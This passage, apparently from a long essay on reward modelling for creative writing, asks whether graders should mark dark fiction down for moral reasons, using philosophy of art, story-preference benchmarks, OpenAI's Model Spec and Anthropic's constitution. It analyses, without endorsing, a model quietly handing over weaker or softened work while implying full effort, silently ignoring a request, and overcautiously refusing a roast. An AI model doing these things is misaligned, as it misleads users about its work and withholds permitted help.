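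Stear's argument does not refute ethicism itself. Stear claims to have defeated only the most prominent of Gaut's three arguments for it; the other two appeal to moral beauty and to art's capacity to teach. *The merited response argument and artistic categories* (2013) also attacks the most prominent argument, contending that it relies on a test of aesthetic relevance that autonomists would reject. Autonomism is still debated too. Bárány (2025), in *Interakció és autonómia*, argues that people who value the autonomy of art should be moderate moralists. Eker (2025), in *How Not to Defend Aesthetic Autonomism*, rejects an attempt to reduce autonomism to the claim that it can be rational to leave an aesthetic judgement unchanged after a moral one.

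### Jokes that are wrong and funny

Comedy is the hardest case for Gaut's view. In *Should I Be Laughing* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2023), an interview about the philosophy of humour, the interviewee recalls that the late twentieth-century consensus seemed to be that moral defects make jokes less funny. Daniel Jacobson challenged this consensus in his 1997 essay "In Praise of Immoral Art".

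Jacobson and Justin D'Arms later used the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring "this isn't funny" from "it would be wrong to laugh at this". A remark whispered at a funeral can be very funny even though it would be very wrong to laugh at it. Even *Against the Moralistic Fallacy* (2012), which defends a modest role for morality in humour, accepts that jokes can be quite funny despite a compelling moral case against them.

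Carroll similarly argues against Gaut that a joke's structure may warrant amusement even though the amusement is immoral. If Gaut answers that "unmerited" includes "morally unmerited", he assumes what he is trying to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that an ideally moral audience wouldn't find a racist joke amusing. That may be true, but it makes a joke's funniness depend on a hypothetical audience, which a developer can't hire to label data.

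A labeller could easily commit this fallacy. The Meta annotator who refused to write a roast had a moral reason not to tell the jokes. A labeller who marked down a finished roast's craft for the same reason would be treating a moral objection as evidence that the jokes were poorly written.

### Moral flaws as merits

Some philosophers go further and argue that a moral flaw can improve a work, a view called immoralism. Eaton (2012), in *Robust Immoralism*, begins with her fondness for Tony Soprano, the murderous mob boss of a television series. She borrows Hume's phrase "rough hero" for such characters, whom viewers like or admire but morally disapprove of. As Veldran (2022) summarises her claim in *Pulling for Moralism*, these works are morally defective because they endorse an immoral character, and this defect makes them aesthetically better by producing a "delicious" ambivalence. Kieran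 defends a different version, in which taking up an immoral perspective in fiction can teach readers something they would not otherwise have understood.

Veldran enjoys the ambivalence but doesn't think it makes the works immoral, because challenging our moral intuitions often improves them. *Immoral Artistry*, which examines *The Sopranos* and *The Wire* closely, argues that immoralists, with Eaton as the main exception, have failed to explain convincingly how an artist would use immorality to good effect. It then criticises Eaton's account as well. Gaut replies that fascination with evil needn't be aesthetic, since people are also curious about Hitler. In response, the College of Charleston notes argue that learning what a vicious state of mind is like has cognitive value and so contributes to a work's value as art.

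Eaton's rough hero would need a third version of the landlord story, one that makes the landlord lovable while clearly showing the old man's suffering. A grader that took points off just because readers grow fond of the landlord would penalise the quality Eaton admires most.

### What each view would ask of a grader

| View | Ironic version | Endorsing version | What the grader has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
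| Hume | No deduction, if irony counts as a mark of blame | Deduction | Whether the work marks vice as vice |
| Gaut | No deduction | Deduction, which other merits can outweigh | The work's attitude |
| Carroll | No deduction | Deduction if morally sensitive readers can't respond as the story needs | The attitude and its effect on uptake |
| Anderson and Dean | No deduction | No deduction for the attitude, but one if the comedy fails | Whether the comedy works |
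| Jacobson | No deduction | No deduction just because it is wrong to laugh | Whether the jokes are funny |
| Eaton and Kieran | No deduction | Possible bonus | Whether the attitude adds ambivalence or insight |

On all these views, a grader is wrong to take a point off the ironic version for its cruelty. Detecting offensive words can't prevent this mistake, because both versions contain the same insults. The versions differ in a few details, such as the guests' silence and the daughter's empty chair, which the grader has to compare with everything the landlord says about himself.

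Those details can come late. Stear describes "seductive works", which draw the audience into an unethical response to make them ashamed of it. A landlord story could be hilarious for nine pages and make readers ashamed of laughing on the tenth, and a grader that judged it early would mistake it for the endorsing version.

A work's explicit moral can also mislead. Gaut points out that a novel may explicitly condemn the sexual activities it describes while dwelling on them with prying titillation. If a grader gave credit for stated condemnation, training could lead a language model to end every dark story with a sentence of disapproval. This would spoil the ironic version, which works because nobody tells the landlord what he is. A generative reward model could at least write out its interpretation of the story's attitude so that a person could check it.

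Ethicism creates a further problem for a developer who scores craft and moral acceptability separately. If Gaut is right, the endorsing version loses points for craft, and it may lose more points for moral acceptability because of the same attitude. The developer can avoid this double deduction by using the moral score only as a limit, as long as the story stays within it.

Finally, the attitude a story expresses may not be clear from the text. Stear notes that two indistinguishable works could differ in what they endorse if one author intended subtle satire and the other meant every word. Gaut similarly observes that a Jewish comedian and a racist can tell the same joke about Jews and express different attitudes, according to College of Charleston notes on another of his essays. A language model's story has no author of that kind, but it does have a brief. A request for a satire on landlords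 supports an ironic reading, while a request for something to turn a landlords' association against its tenants supports a sincere one. On Gaut's view, the same story could therefore deserve different scores under the two briefs. If the brief asks only for a cruel narrator, the grader has to decide from the text alone, and careful readers may disagree.

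## The view that the score should predict what readers prefer

A developer could set aside the philosophical argument and ask which version of the landlord story people like more. A reward model predicts people's choices. If 62% of readers pick a mild story over a cruel one, a score gap of 0.5 in the mild story's favour is correct, just as a forecast of a 62% chance of rain is correct if it rains on 62% of such days. The cruel story loses points for its content, but on this view the penalty reflects what readers prefer, and a model without that penalty would be less accurate.

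One advantage of this approach is that developers can test a prediction by collecting new choices from readers, while there is no comparable test for whether a joke merits amusement. The approach also keeps the developer's own squeamishness or love of shock out of the score. Dark writing can benefit too, because the crueller of two jokes should get the higher score if readers prefer it. On this view, a penalty for moral disapproval is an error only when it is larger or smaller than the one readers apply.

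But readers differ, so the score depends on who labels the stories. Suppose people who enjoy dark fiction pick story A, with its cruel narrator, 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 40% of the time. If one labeller in ten enjoys dark fiction, the group picks A 44% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the mild story B 0.24 higher. If nine in ten do, the group picks A 76% of the time, and the model learns to score A 1.15 higher. Each model accurately predicts the preferences of its own labellers. But people who ask for a cruel narrator probably resemble the second group of labellers, so the first model would be wrong about the users it is meant to serve.

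### Who the raters are and what they judge

Hired labellers read whatever the developer sends them. The InstructGPT contractors' choices, for example, predict what similar people would pick when following OpenAI's instructions, which may differ from what a horror fan would pick for pleasure.

*LitBench* takes its labels from votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to prompts. Voters choose what they read, so anyone who hates gore can skip a gory story, and nobody tells them what to judge. That makes them closer to willing readers than contractors are, although the forum isn't devoted to dark fiction. The *LitBench* preprint acknowledges that Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged.

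The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* had much more detailed instructions. Eleven people from a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese, labelled its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. They passed a test in critiquing creative texts, trained for eight hours and then scored each text from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The scoring criteria include consistent characters, believable dialogue and a style that suits the intended audience. None of the criteria is moral, so these labels measure craft more closely than ordinary preference labels do. But an annotator could still give a story a 2 instead of a 3 because they find it repellent.

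It isn't clear how far one group's taste predicts another's. LitBench trained a scalar reward model on Reddit votes, and the model picked the more popular story in 78% of unseen Reddit pairs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 American and British crowdworkers compared the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, a weak result for a comparison between the two extremes of 64 stories. The same reward model scored between 47% and 67% on five other test sets, which consisted largely of edited AI drafts and drew partly on expert judgements.

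*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the other direction. On its benchmark, StoryRMB, a model has to pick the best of four stories. WQRM, a reward model based on edits to writing, picked correctly 24.0% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

In each of these tests the raters and the kind of text changed together, so either could explain the drop. None of these projects ran the cleaner test of having crowdworkers, professional writers and fans of the genre rate the same stories. Preferences within a single group do seem stable enough to predict. LitBench cites 1982 psychological research in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry.

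### Whether disapproval lowers people's ratings

If moral disapproval did not affect what people like, an accurate reward model would have no penalty to learn. Psychologists have tested for such an effect mostly with pictures, and mostly by changing what people believe about the artist, so applying their results to fiction involves some guesswork.

The most relevant work, Liao's unpublished manuscript *Genre Moderates Morality's Influence on Aesthetics*, is about the morality of artworks themselves. It reports that people's moral evaluation of a work influenced their aesthetic evaluation in the same direction. Two further studies found that genre can alter this influence. If the same is true of stories, a penalty estimated from family dramas would be the wrong size for predicting what readers think of horror.

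The other experiments keep the work the same and change the artist's biography. *Art perception is affected by negative knowledge about famous and unknown artists* paired paintings with negative or neutral facts about the painter. Across two experiments, people liked the paintings less and found them more arousing when the facts were negative. The facts also affected judgements of quality, for both famous and unknown painters. In the second experiment, brain recordings differed as early as 110 to 160 milliseconds after the painting appeared, at a stage linked to basic visual processing. Such an early difference is hard to explain as deliberate protest, so telling people to set moral feelings aside might not fully work.

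Chituc (2020) ran a preregistered online study in which a biography presented the artist as a villain, a victim or neither. Of 235 recruits, 159 remained in the final sample. Participants liked the villain's work less than the victim's or the neutral artist's, and rated it lower for quality and interest (p < .005 for the comparisons). Ratings of the victim's and the neutral artist's work did not differ. The p-value doesn't measure how large the drop was, so a developer couldn't use it to decide how many points of reward to deduct.

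The thesis *Two sides of the same mind* reports that adults and children aged seven and eight liked pictures less when the content displayed the artist's moral character, but overall judged them just as good. Children aged four and five thought the pictures they liked less were also worse.

If adults respond to stories as they did to those pictures, asking labellers "Which do you prefer?" would add a moral penalty to the labels, while asking "Which is better written?" would mostly keep it out. Both sets of answers would accurately record human judgement. However, Chituc's participants did lower their quality ratings, so changing the question may not be enough.

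People can also express disapproval in ways other than a low rating, such as calling for censorship. PsyPost's *Sexual assault accusations trigger stronger calls for artistic censorship than murder* covers research by Rebecka Hahnel-Peeters and colleagues on how Americans respond when an artist is accused of a crime. A labeller who thinks nobody should publish a particular story can express that in a preference pair only by picking the other story.

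These biographical effects may all be weaker for text from a language model, which has no criminal past. *Separating art from the artist* describes the idea that people treat an artwork as an extension of the artist. A labeller might similarly hold a narrator's cruelty against the story's writer, whether human or model, but these experiments did not test that.

### How well models predict preferences between stories

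WritingPreferenceBench, LitBench and StoryRMB all test whether a grader picks the text people preferred. Ranges show the lowest and highest scores across models, and those for WritingPreferenceBench cover both languages.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Scalar reward models | LLM judges | Generative reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | 50% | 47–63% | 42–69% | 50–82% |
| LitBench | 50% | 78% (best, trained on LitBench) | 58–73% | 78% naming only the winner, 72% reasoning first (both trained on LitBench) |
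| StoryRMB | 25% | 15–50%; 75% for the best one trained on story preferences | 24–66% | – |

WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated screen removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. In English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the researchers describe the pairs as matched for length. A grader that favored longer texts might therefore gain an advantage.

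Scalar models averaged 52.7% on the benchmark and LLM judges 53.9%. The 81.8% often quoted beside these averages comes from one generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages. Two of the eight results behind the scalar average are identical in every genre even though they come from different models, which suggests a copying error, but leaving both out would raise the average only to 54.7%. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the English pairs right, far more than chance would explain, so the average does not show that scalar models in general are guessing.

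Humour was harder to judge than most genres. The best generative model chose correctly in 89.6% of English fiction pairs but 72.9% of pairs in the "funny" category, which covers internet in-jokes and deliberate nonsense. The LLM judges scored between 40.5% and 58.5% on those English humour pairs.

Newer judges have not improved much. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge set-ups on 526 WritingPreferenceBench pairs and found an average accuracy of 57.8%. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and its choice changed on 46% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. A judge gets half marks for a pair when its choice changes, so these figures imply that GPT-5.2 was right on only about 55% of the remaining pairs.

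LitBench looks easier, perhaps because people wrote all of its stories. Its 2,480 test pairs come from stories with at least ten upvotes. Their vote counts had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner had to be the later post, so that it could not have won just by being visible for longer. The researchers also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. After training on 43,827 similar pairs, the best scalar model and the best generative model that simply named the winner both reached 78%. Generative models trained to write out their reasoning first reached only 72%, the opposite of what the WritingPreferenceBench results would suggest.

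Three of LitBench's six candidate prompts applied the prediction view by having the judge predict which story would receive more upvotes on Reddit, rather than decide which was better.

StoryRMB has 1,133 sets of four stories, and Xia and colleagues obtained the labels in three ways:

- In 509 sets, the winner is a human-written story from WritingPrompts. The researchers presumed it was best and kept the set if annotators confirmed this.
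- In 394 sets, four language models largely agreed on a ranking. Annotators checked it, and if they could not decide, the models' ranking stood.
- In 230 sets, the language models disagreed, so annotators ranked the stories themselves.

The annotators were graduates recruited as students of English. GPT-4o did best of the existing models at 66.3%, and a reward model that Xia and colleagues trained reached 75.0%. Random guessing gets 25% here, so 66.3% is a better result than it would be on the other two benchmarks. But more than a third of the labels originally came from language models, so StoryRMB partly measures whether one language model's choices match those of others.

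### What the benchmarks reveal about dark stories

None of the three benchmarks labels stories for moral content, and StoryRMB may contain very few dark ones. Xia and colleagues removed any of its premises that seemed "culturally sensitive" and had GPT-4o check the human-written stories for material such as violence or explicit content. GPT-4o flagged none. That is surprising because the stories come from a forum that LitBench also sampled, and in about 4% of LitBench's pairs, the two stories differ in how vividly they depict pain, illness or death. Either GPT-4o was very lenient or the stories were unusually mild.

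WritingPreferenceBench has no stated filter for dark content, but its published examples are gentle. They include a poem about a grandmother's refrigerator and a story in which neighbours make peace. All its texts come from language models, many of which have had safety training that may discourage cruelty.

LitBench has no stated content filter either, and it offers the only direct evidence about readers' taste for dark material. The researchers trained a simple model to predict winners from features of the stories. Dialogue with "wit, irony, or dark humor" counted in a story's favour, with a weight of 0.139, while vivid pain, illness or death counted slightly against it, at −0.054. Sustained first-person narration had the largest reported weight, at −0.288, so a story narrated by a boastful landlord might lose more votes for its first-person narration than for what he does to his tenant.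 These weights describe correlations, and the model was right only 61.2% of the time, but they don't suggest a general dislike of dark material. The researchers also read 50 pairs, and one of the winners was a story about a captor called "Decimator", with humour on the edge of obscenity.

LitBench's minimum of ten upvotes could hide some disapproval. A story that repels its first few readers may never collect ten upvotes, so the data would leave out the stories that readers disliked most, even as losers.

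High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about moral penalties. A grader could be wrong about every LitBench pair whose stories differ in vivid suffering and still score almost 96%. To test the prediction view on dark fiction, a developer would need many pairs that contain it, labelled by people who might have asked for it.

### AI stories ranked above New Yorker fiction

EQ-Bench Creative Writing is a public leaderboard where an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores stories against 22 criteria. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored fiction from the New Yorker the same way. The magazine's stories scored 78.61, below GPT-5.2 at 83.80 and two Claude models at about 82. Two collections of amateur fiction scored 60.89 and 45.81.

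The researchers find it implausible that a model writing in one pass could beat professionals who revise for months. They blame the criteria, none of which measures narrative tension. To measure it, they had a language model read each story sentence by sentence and guess the ending 100 times at each point. On average, 76.5% of guesses about the New Yorker stories were wrong, compared with 63.0% for stories by the top ten models. Once at least 80% of the text was visible, the figures were 60.7% and 21.5%. When five expert annotators rated six generated stories, those with less predictable endings tended to get higher ratings for tension.

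The result is harder to interpret if the goal is to predict what readers prefer. The magazine's editors chose the New Yorker stories, and Sui and colleagues did not ask general readers whether they preferred those stories to GPT-5.2's. The judge clearly disagrees with literary editors, but much of the public might too. The comparison also favoured the language models in one respect, because the criteria include following instructions and the magazine's writers were not responding to the leaderboard's prompts.

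Human labels in StoryRMB provide some support for this view. Xia and colleagues report that existing reward models were much worse at picking the preferred story when a person had written it. One LLM-based scoring method picked the preferred story in 94% of sets written entirely by language models, but in 54% of sets where the preferred story was by a person. The 94% figure may be too high because language models helped label those sets.

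Sui and colleagues do not explain their finding in moral terms, but it makes a disapproval penalty harder to measure. A judge that penalizes open endings could give a cruel story a lower score for that reason, and an observer might attribute the lower score to moral disapproval.

### Scoring for particular readers

If preferences differ between groups, a developer can fit a separate set of scores for each group. In the earlier example, the gap would be 1.39 in favour of story A for readers who enjoy dark fiction, and 0.41 in favour of story B for everyone else. The pooled model's gap of 0.24 in favour of B was in the wrong direction for the first group and too small for the second.

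The language model also needs evidence of which group it is writing for. The brief is often good evidence, because someone who asks for a cruel narrator has shown a taste for one. The simplest form of audience scoring may be to recruit labellers who would plausibly have written the brief and ask them to judge the story as its intended readers. This could work without collecting any personal data.

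Scoring for individuals needs far more labels. Suppose one reader picks the milder of two equally good stories 62% of the time. A developer would need about 67 of that reader's choices, all between stories that differed only in cruelty, to distinguish this preference from a coin toss with 95% confidence. Few people would supply that many. In practice, the developer would have to borrow information from similar readers, and would again have to decide which readers count as similar.

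A reward model that accurately predicts readers' preferences also reproduces their prejudices, including any that lead them to judge a cruel landlady more harshly than a cruel landlord. Dividing readers into groups doesn't remove such a prejudice if most of the groups share it. A developer who corrects for it has decided to exclude some preferences, and then has to explain why squeamishness about cruelty should still affect the score.

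A text may affect people other than its reader. Someone who commissions a vicious monologue about a real neighbour may be delighted with it, and a perfectly personalised reward model would then give it a high score.

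## The view that the score should follow rules on what the model may write

The neighbour in that monologue has no say in the score, because he didn't write the brief and will never label the text. A developer can protect him with a rule against abusing real private people, and give the monologue a low score however funny it is. On this view, developers should score all creative writing this way, first deciding what the model may write, for whom and in which circumstances, and then using the score to enforce that decision.

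The main argument is that a reward changes what a language model will write in the future, whereas a critic who praises a vicious novel affects the sales of a book that already exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts the number of people who use such systems in the hundreds of millions. On this view, the company that sets the reward is more like a publisher than a critic, and it should give some brilliant texts a low score, just as a publisher can admire a manuscript and still decline to print it.

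A policy can also address risks that a critic doesn't have to consider. Suppose a million users ask for a scene in which a character makes a poison, and one in 100,000 of them wants to use it. If every scene contains a working method, ten would-be poisoners get one, and reading the scenes closely wouldn't reveal who they are. A developer who believes that rewarding cruel fiction makes a model behave worse elsewhere has another reason for a strict policy (see "Whether rewarding cruel fiction makes a model behave worse").

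If nobody writes a rule for offensive stories, the reward model can still learn one from its labellers. In an earlier example, half the labellers privately marked story A down for its cruelty, and the reward model learned a penalty of about 0.6 that nobody had chosen. A written rule has authors and a date, and people who dislike it can object. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate which content it should refuse, because the model would decide. Dozens of employees have contributed text to OpenAI's rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the rules, and made changes where they didn't. More people therefore had a say in these rules than in the response rankings for InstructGPT, which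 came from about 40 contractors, although OpenAI ran the survey itself and chose which changes to adopt.

### What OpenAI's rules allow in fiction

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, was strict about content unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule and one of the people who wrote it, who acknowledged that sexuality and nudity matter in some creative work.

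In February 2025 OpenAI loosened this considerably. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises the new version, which sorts risky content into three tiers:

- **Prohibited:** sexual content involving minors, and nothing else.
- **Restricted:** hazardous information and sensitive personal data.
- **Sensitive:** erotica and gore, which the model may write in some contexts.

The sensitive tier matters most for dark fiction. It says the model should avoid erotica, extreme gore, and scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex unless they suit the context. Creative work is among the possible contexts the rule lists, along with science, history and news. The material must still be appropriate in that context, so Fandom Pulse's *ChatGPT Bows To Pornographers In New OpenAI Update*, a hostile article that quotes the wording, overstates the change when it concludes that users can now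 write outright pornography. The ban on sexual content involving minors applies "whether fictional or real", so no brief can lift it. The same version has rules against promoting violent extremism, against hateful content directed at protected groups, and against abuse.

Whether a rule applies can depend on who is asking and what they asked for. By October 2025, OpenAI's rules and instructions for its models had five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules. OpenAI can vary system rules, for example according to the user's age. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank below these, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context alone can override. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request overrides the guideline against swearing. A request to write a boastful, cruel landlord presumably overrides a default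 towards politeness in the same way.

OpenAI applies this reasoning to comedy. When a user asks for a roast, it wants the model in most cases to put that request ahead of the lower-ranking policy against abuse. The Meta annotator who refused to write a roast for Llama 2-Chat did the opposite.

In December 2025 OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them. A grader would have to decide whether this principle covers a short story with a violent narrator, which is not obviously immersive roleplay because the teenager reads it rather than acting in it.

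OpenAI reorganised the whole document on 29 October 2026 around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it did so because the form of a response should suit each user's preferences, as shown by the user's comments and context. This reasoning supports giving a cruel narrator to a user who asked for one.

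In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi finds the red lines unchanged and the order of authority much as before. But OpenAI says in its note on the update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, that it adjusted some behavioural defaults, so the 2025 wording on erotica and gore may not reflect the current default.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, and *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training and expects that explaining its reasons thoroughly will make good values more likely. thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles for action, and the constitution as more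 concerned with character and virtue.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that bears directly on how to score dark fiction. Under that passage, if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not hand over weaker work while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may decline to write the cruel landlord without explaining why, but it shouldn't write a limp, polite landlord and present him as a genuine attempt.

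A disapproval penalty rewards the model for softening the narrator, even if the model doesn't admit that it did so. If Anthropic's graders applied such a penalty, training would push Claude away from the company's policy.

### From a written principle to a score

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) describes one way to turn written principles into training data. A language model writes two responses to a prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with one principle from a list, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response fits the principle better. The probabilities it gives the two answers become the label for the pair. Anthropic used these labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

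If the feedback model gives story A a probability of p, the loss from the opening section becomes:

loss = −p × log P(A preferred) − (1 − p) × log P(B preferred)

The loss is smallest when the gap r(A) − r(B) equals log(p/(1 − p)), so the principle affects the reward only through p.

One of the 2022 principles favours the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It works well for advice but poorly for writing a cruel landlord, who is none of those things. Suppose a developer uses this principle for half the labels and a principle about craft for the other half. The feedback model gives story A 20% under the first and 67% under the second. The labels average 43.5%, so story A scores 0.26 below the mild story B. The developer may never have meant the politeness principle to apply to fiction.

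Rubrics are a more direct method. A grader checks each item on the list, multiplies each result by the item's weight and adds up the points. Some items can act as gates, so that a single failure decides the whole score. OpenAI's levels of authority would translate fairly naturally into such a rubric:

| Level of the rule | Who can change it | How a grader could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Fail any response that breaks it |
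| System | OpenAI | Fail the response if the rule covers this user and product |
| Developer and user defaults | Someone with enough authority, by explicit instruction | Deduct points unless an instruction overrides the default |
| Guideline | Anyone, including through context | Deduct points only if nothing in the brief points the other way |

To apply these rules, the grader would need the story, the brief, the developer's instructions and the user's likely age, because the same text could be allowed for an adult but not for a 14-year-old. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response can't make that distinction unless the prompt reveals the user's age.

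### Two rubrics for the landlord story

Suppose the brief is for a darkly comic story for adults in which a landlord boasts about evicting an old man in January. The question in the first rubric is, "Is this appropriate?"

- The content is appropriate (4 points).
- The language is respectful (3 points).
- The writing is good (3 points).

The second asks, "Does this fulfil the brief, and does it break a listed rule?"

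- The landlord narrates throughout and boasts about the eviction (4 points).
- The story is darkly comic (3 points).
- The writing is good (3 points).
- The total is 0 if the story contains sexual content involving a minor, usable instructions for serious harm, or abuse of a real private person. The grader must quote the offending passage.

The marks below are invented, but a reasonable grader could give them.

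| Story | "Is this appropriate?" | Brief and listed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic landlord, whose guests stop laughing | 4 | 9 |
| Endorsing landlord, whose guests roar with laughter | 4 | 8 |
| Mild story B, with a slightly rude narrator | 9 | 5 |
| Ironic landlord who also gives a working poison recipe | 3 | 0 |

Under the first rubric, the ironic story gets 1 point for content, none for respectful language and full marks for its prose, so it scores five points below the mild story. Under the second rubric, it scores four points above the mild story. Suppose the developer divides each total by ten and trains a model with β set to 0.5. If the model was equally likely to write either story before training, the first rubric leads it to write the mild story 2.7 times as often as the ironic one, and the second leads it to write the ironic story 2.2 times as often as the mild one.

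The first rubric is also worse at preventing harm. It scores the poison recipe only one point below the harmless ironic version, because the ironic version has already lost most of its appropriateness points. After training, the model would write the harmless version only 1.2 times as often as the poison recipe.

The second rubric raises that ratio to 6 to 1, which is still far too low for a poison recipe. A total of 0 penalizes the recipe but doesn't effectively ban it. If the developer replaced the 0 with −20 points, the ratio would rise to about 330 to 1. A strict rule needs a score for violations that is well below the ordinary range, and the developer can set one without changing the scores of stories that break no rule.

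Both rubrics barely distinguish irony from endorsement. The endorsing version loses a point for comedy because this grader finds it less funny without the awkward silence at dinner, but no listed rule covers contempt for poor tenants. Someone who agrees with Gaut that the attitude itself is a flaw would want a further deduction, and for that the developer would have to write a rule about endorsement that a grader could apply consistently.

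### Whether graders follow the published rules

Outsiders can read the rules but usually not the instructions that graders receive. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe. Its rule on roasts describes what the finished model should do. A grader used in training might have a matching instruction, a general one about respectful language, or none. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, so a specialised grader may or may not have to follow it.

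OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The company has released test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with the Spec. Testers can easily catch a model that refuses to write a roast, but a weak roast is harder to catch because they need some idea of how good it could have been.

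Users notice the mismatch too. PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI* reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults from that December. A user on OpenAI's community forum then complained about a ChatGPT reply stating that it would never allow explicit content again. The complaint is weak evidence because a chatbot's description of its own policy can be wrong, and the complaint contains no information about the graders.

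A grader can misapply even the published rule where its wording is vague. The February 2025 exception for creative work applies where sensitive content is "appropriate", the same word that lowered the ironic landlord story's score under the first rubric. A grader biased against gore can judge it inappropriate in a horror story and treat that as following the rule. "Extreme" gore is similarly open to interpretation. Under the second rubric, a biased grader can still take points off under the criterion "the writing is good", but it must quote a passage before failing a story outright, so that decision can be checked.

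Broad values may make this problem worse. OpenAI's "care" could support a deduction for the landlord's cruelty, while "faithfulness to human intent" supports giving the user what he asked for. But Anthropic makes a good argument that no list of rules can anticipate every story, and that a grader may handle a strange case better if it understands the reasons for a rule. Either way, the result depends on how the grader interprets the text, which readers can't learn from a published value.

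Concrete examples could narrow the room for interpretation. OpenAI illustrates one principle with a request for a tobacco company's business plan. A response that gives the plan is compliant, and one that first demands an ethical justification is a violation. A developer could write a similar pair for fiction, in which one landlord stays in character to the last line and another suddenly repents in the final paragraph, and mark the second as the violation. The examples would have to be hard ones. In the October 2026 version, thezvi complains, many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

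Written rules can also serve interests that have little to do with harm. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. A company is entitled to avoid embarrassment, but a story that embarrasses it may be harmless. If the rubric lists harm and embarrassment to the company separately, people can at least argue about each deduction on its merits.

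A reward model can also become outdated when the rules change. A scalar model trained on labels from 2024 may keep penalising gore in fiction after the developer has permitted it, and fixing this takes new labels and more training. With a rubric, the developer can edit one line and grade the stories again.

### What the model should write instead

A low score for one response helps only if a better response scores higher. Suppose the brief asks for the landlord story with a working poison recipe. The model could write the full story but leave the method vague, refuse openly, or write a pleasant story about a landlord without mentioning that it ignored the request. A rule against the recipe doesn't determine how these three responses should rank.

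In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its guidance on refusals with what it calls safe completion, which it expects to produce more helpful and transparent responses near safety limits. That suggests ranking the story with a vague method first. Anthropic's passage on weaker work suggests ranking the open refusal above the response about tomatoes. A rubric could follow both by rewarding the model for writing whatever the rules still permit and deducting points when it leaves something out without saying so.

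The example also suggests that rules about harm outside the story may restrict fiction relatively little, because readers rarely need a usable recipe to believe that a character has poisoned someone. A rule against cruelty would restrict it far more, since the story in the example is about the landlord's cruelty.

### A correct rule can hide good writing

Some rules exclude good work. Parts of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, a celebrated novel whose narrator sexually abuses a child, might well break OpenAI's rule on minors. A developer can have excellent reasons to stop a model from producing such passages on request. But Nabokov's passages and a clumsy imitation would get the same low score, so the score wouldn't measure the quality of the prose.

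This matters when somebody also uses the score to measure quality, for example to rank language models by their fiction or to pick the best draft for a magazine. It doesn't matter if the score is used only for training, where the point is to stop the model from writing either text. Llama 2's switch to the safety score also hides differences in craft for the prompts it affects. A developer can avoid the confusion by recording rule violations separately from how well a story fulfilled its brief.

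Even in training, rules of this kind can determine only part of the score. Most dark stories break none of them, and they don't distinguish a brilliantly written cruel landlord from a dull one. In the second rubric, a story earns every point above zero for following the brief, being funny and being well written. The developer still has to decide whether those points should reflect a critic's judgement of craft or a prediction of what readers will like.

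## Whether current graders mark writing down for moral reasons

A grader may already be marking stories down for cruelty, however its developer decides to award points. A direct test would score pairs of equally good stories that differ only in moral content, but no study appears to have done this with reward models or LLM judges. The story benchmarks can't replace such a test because they don't label stories by moral content.

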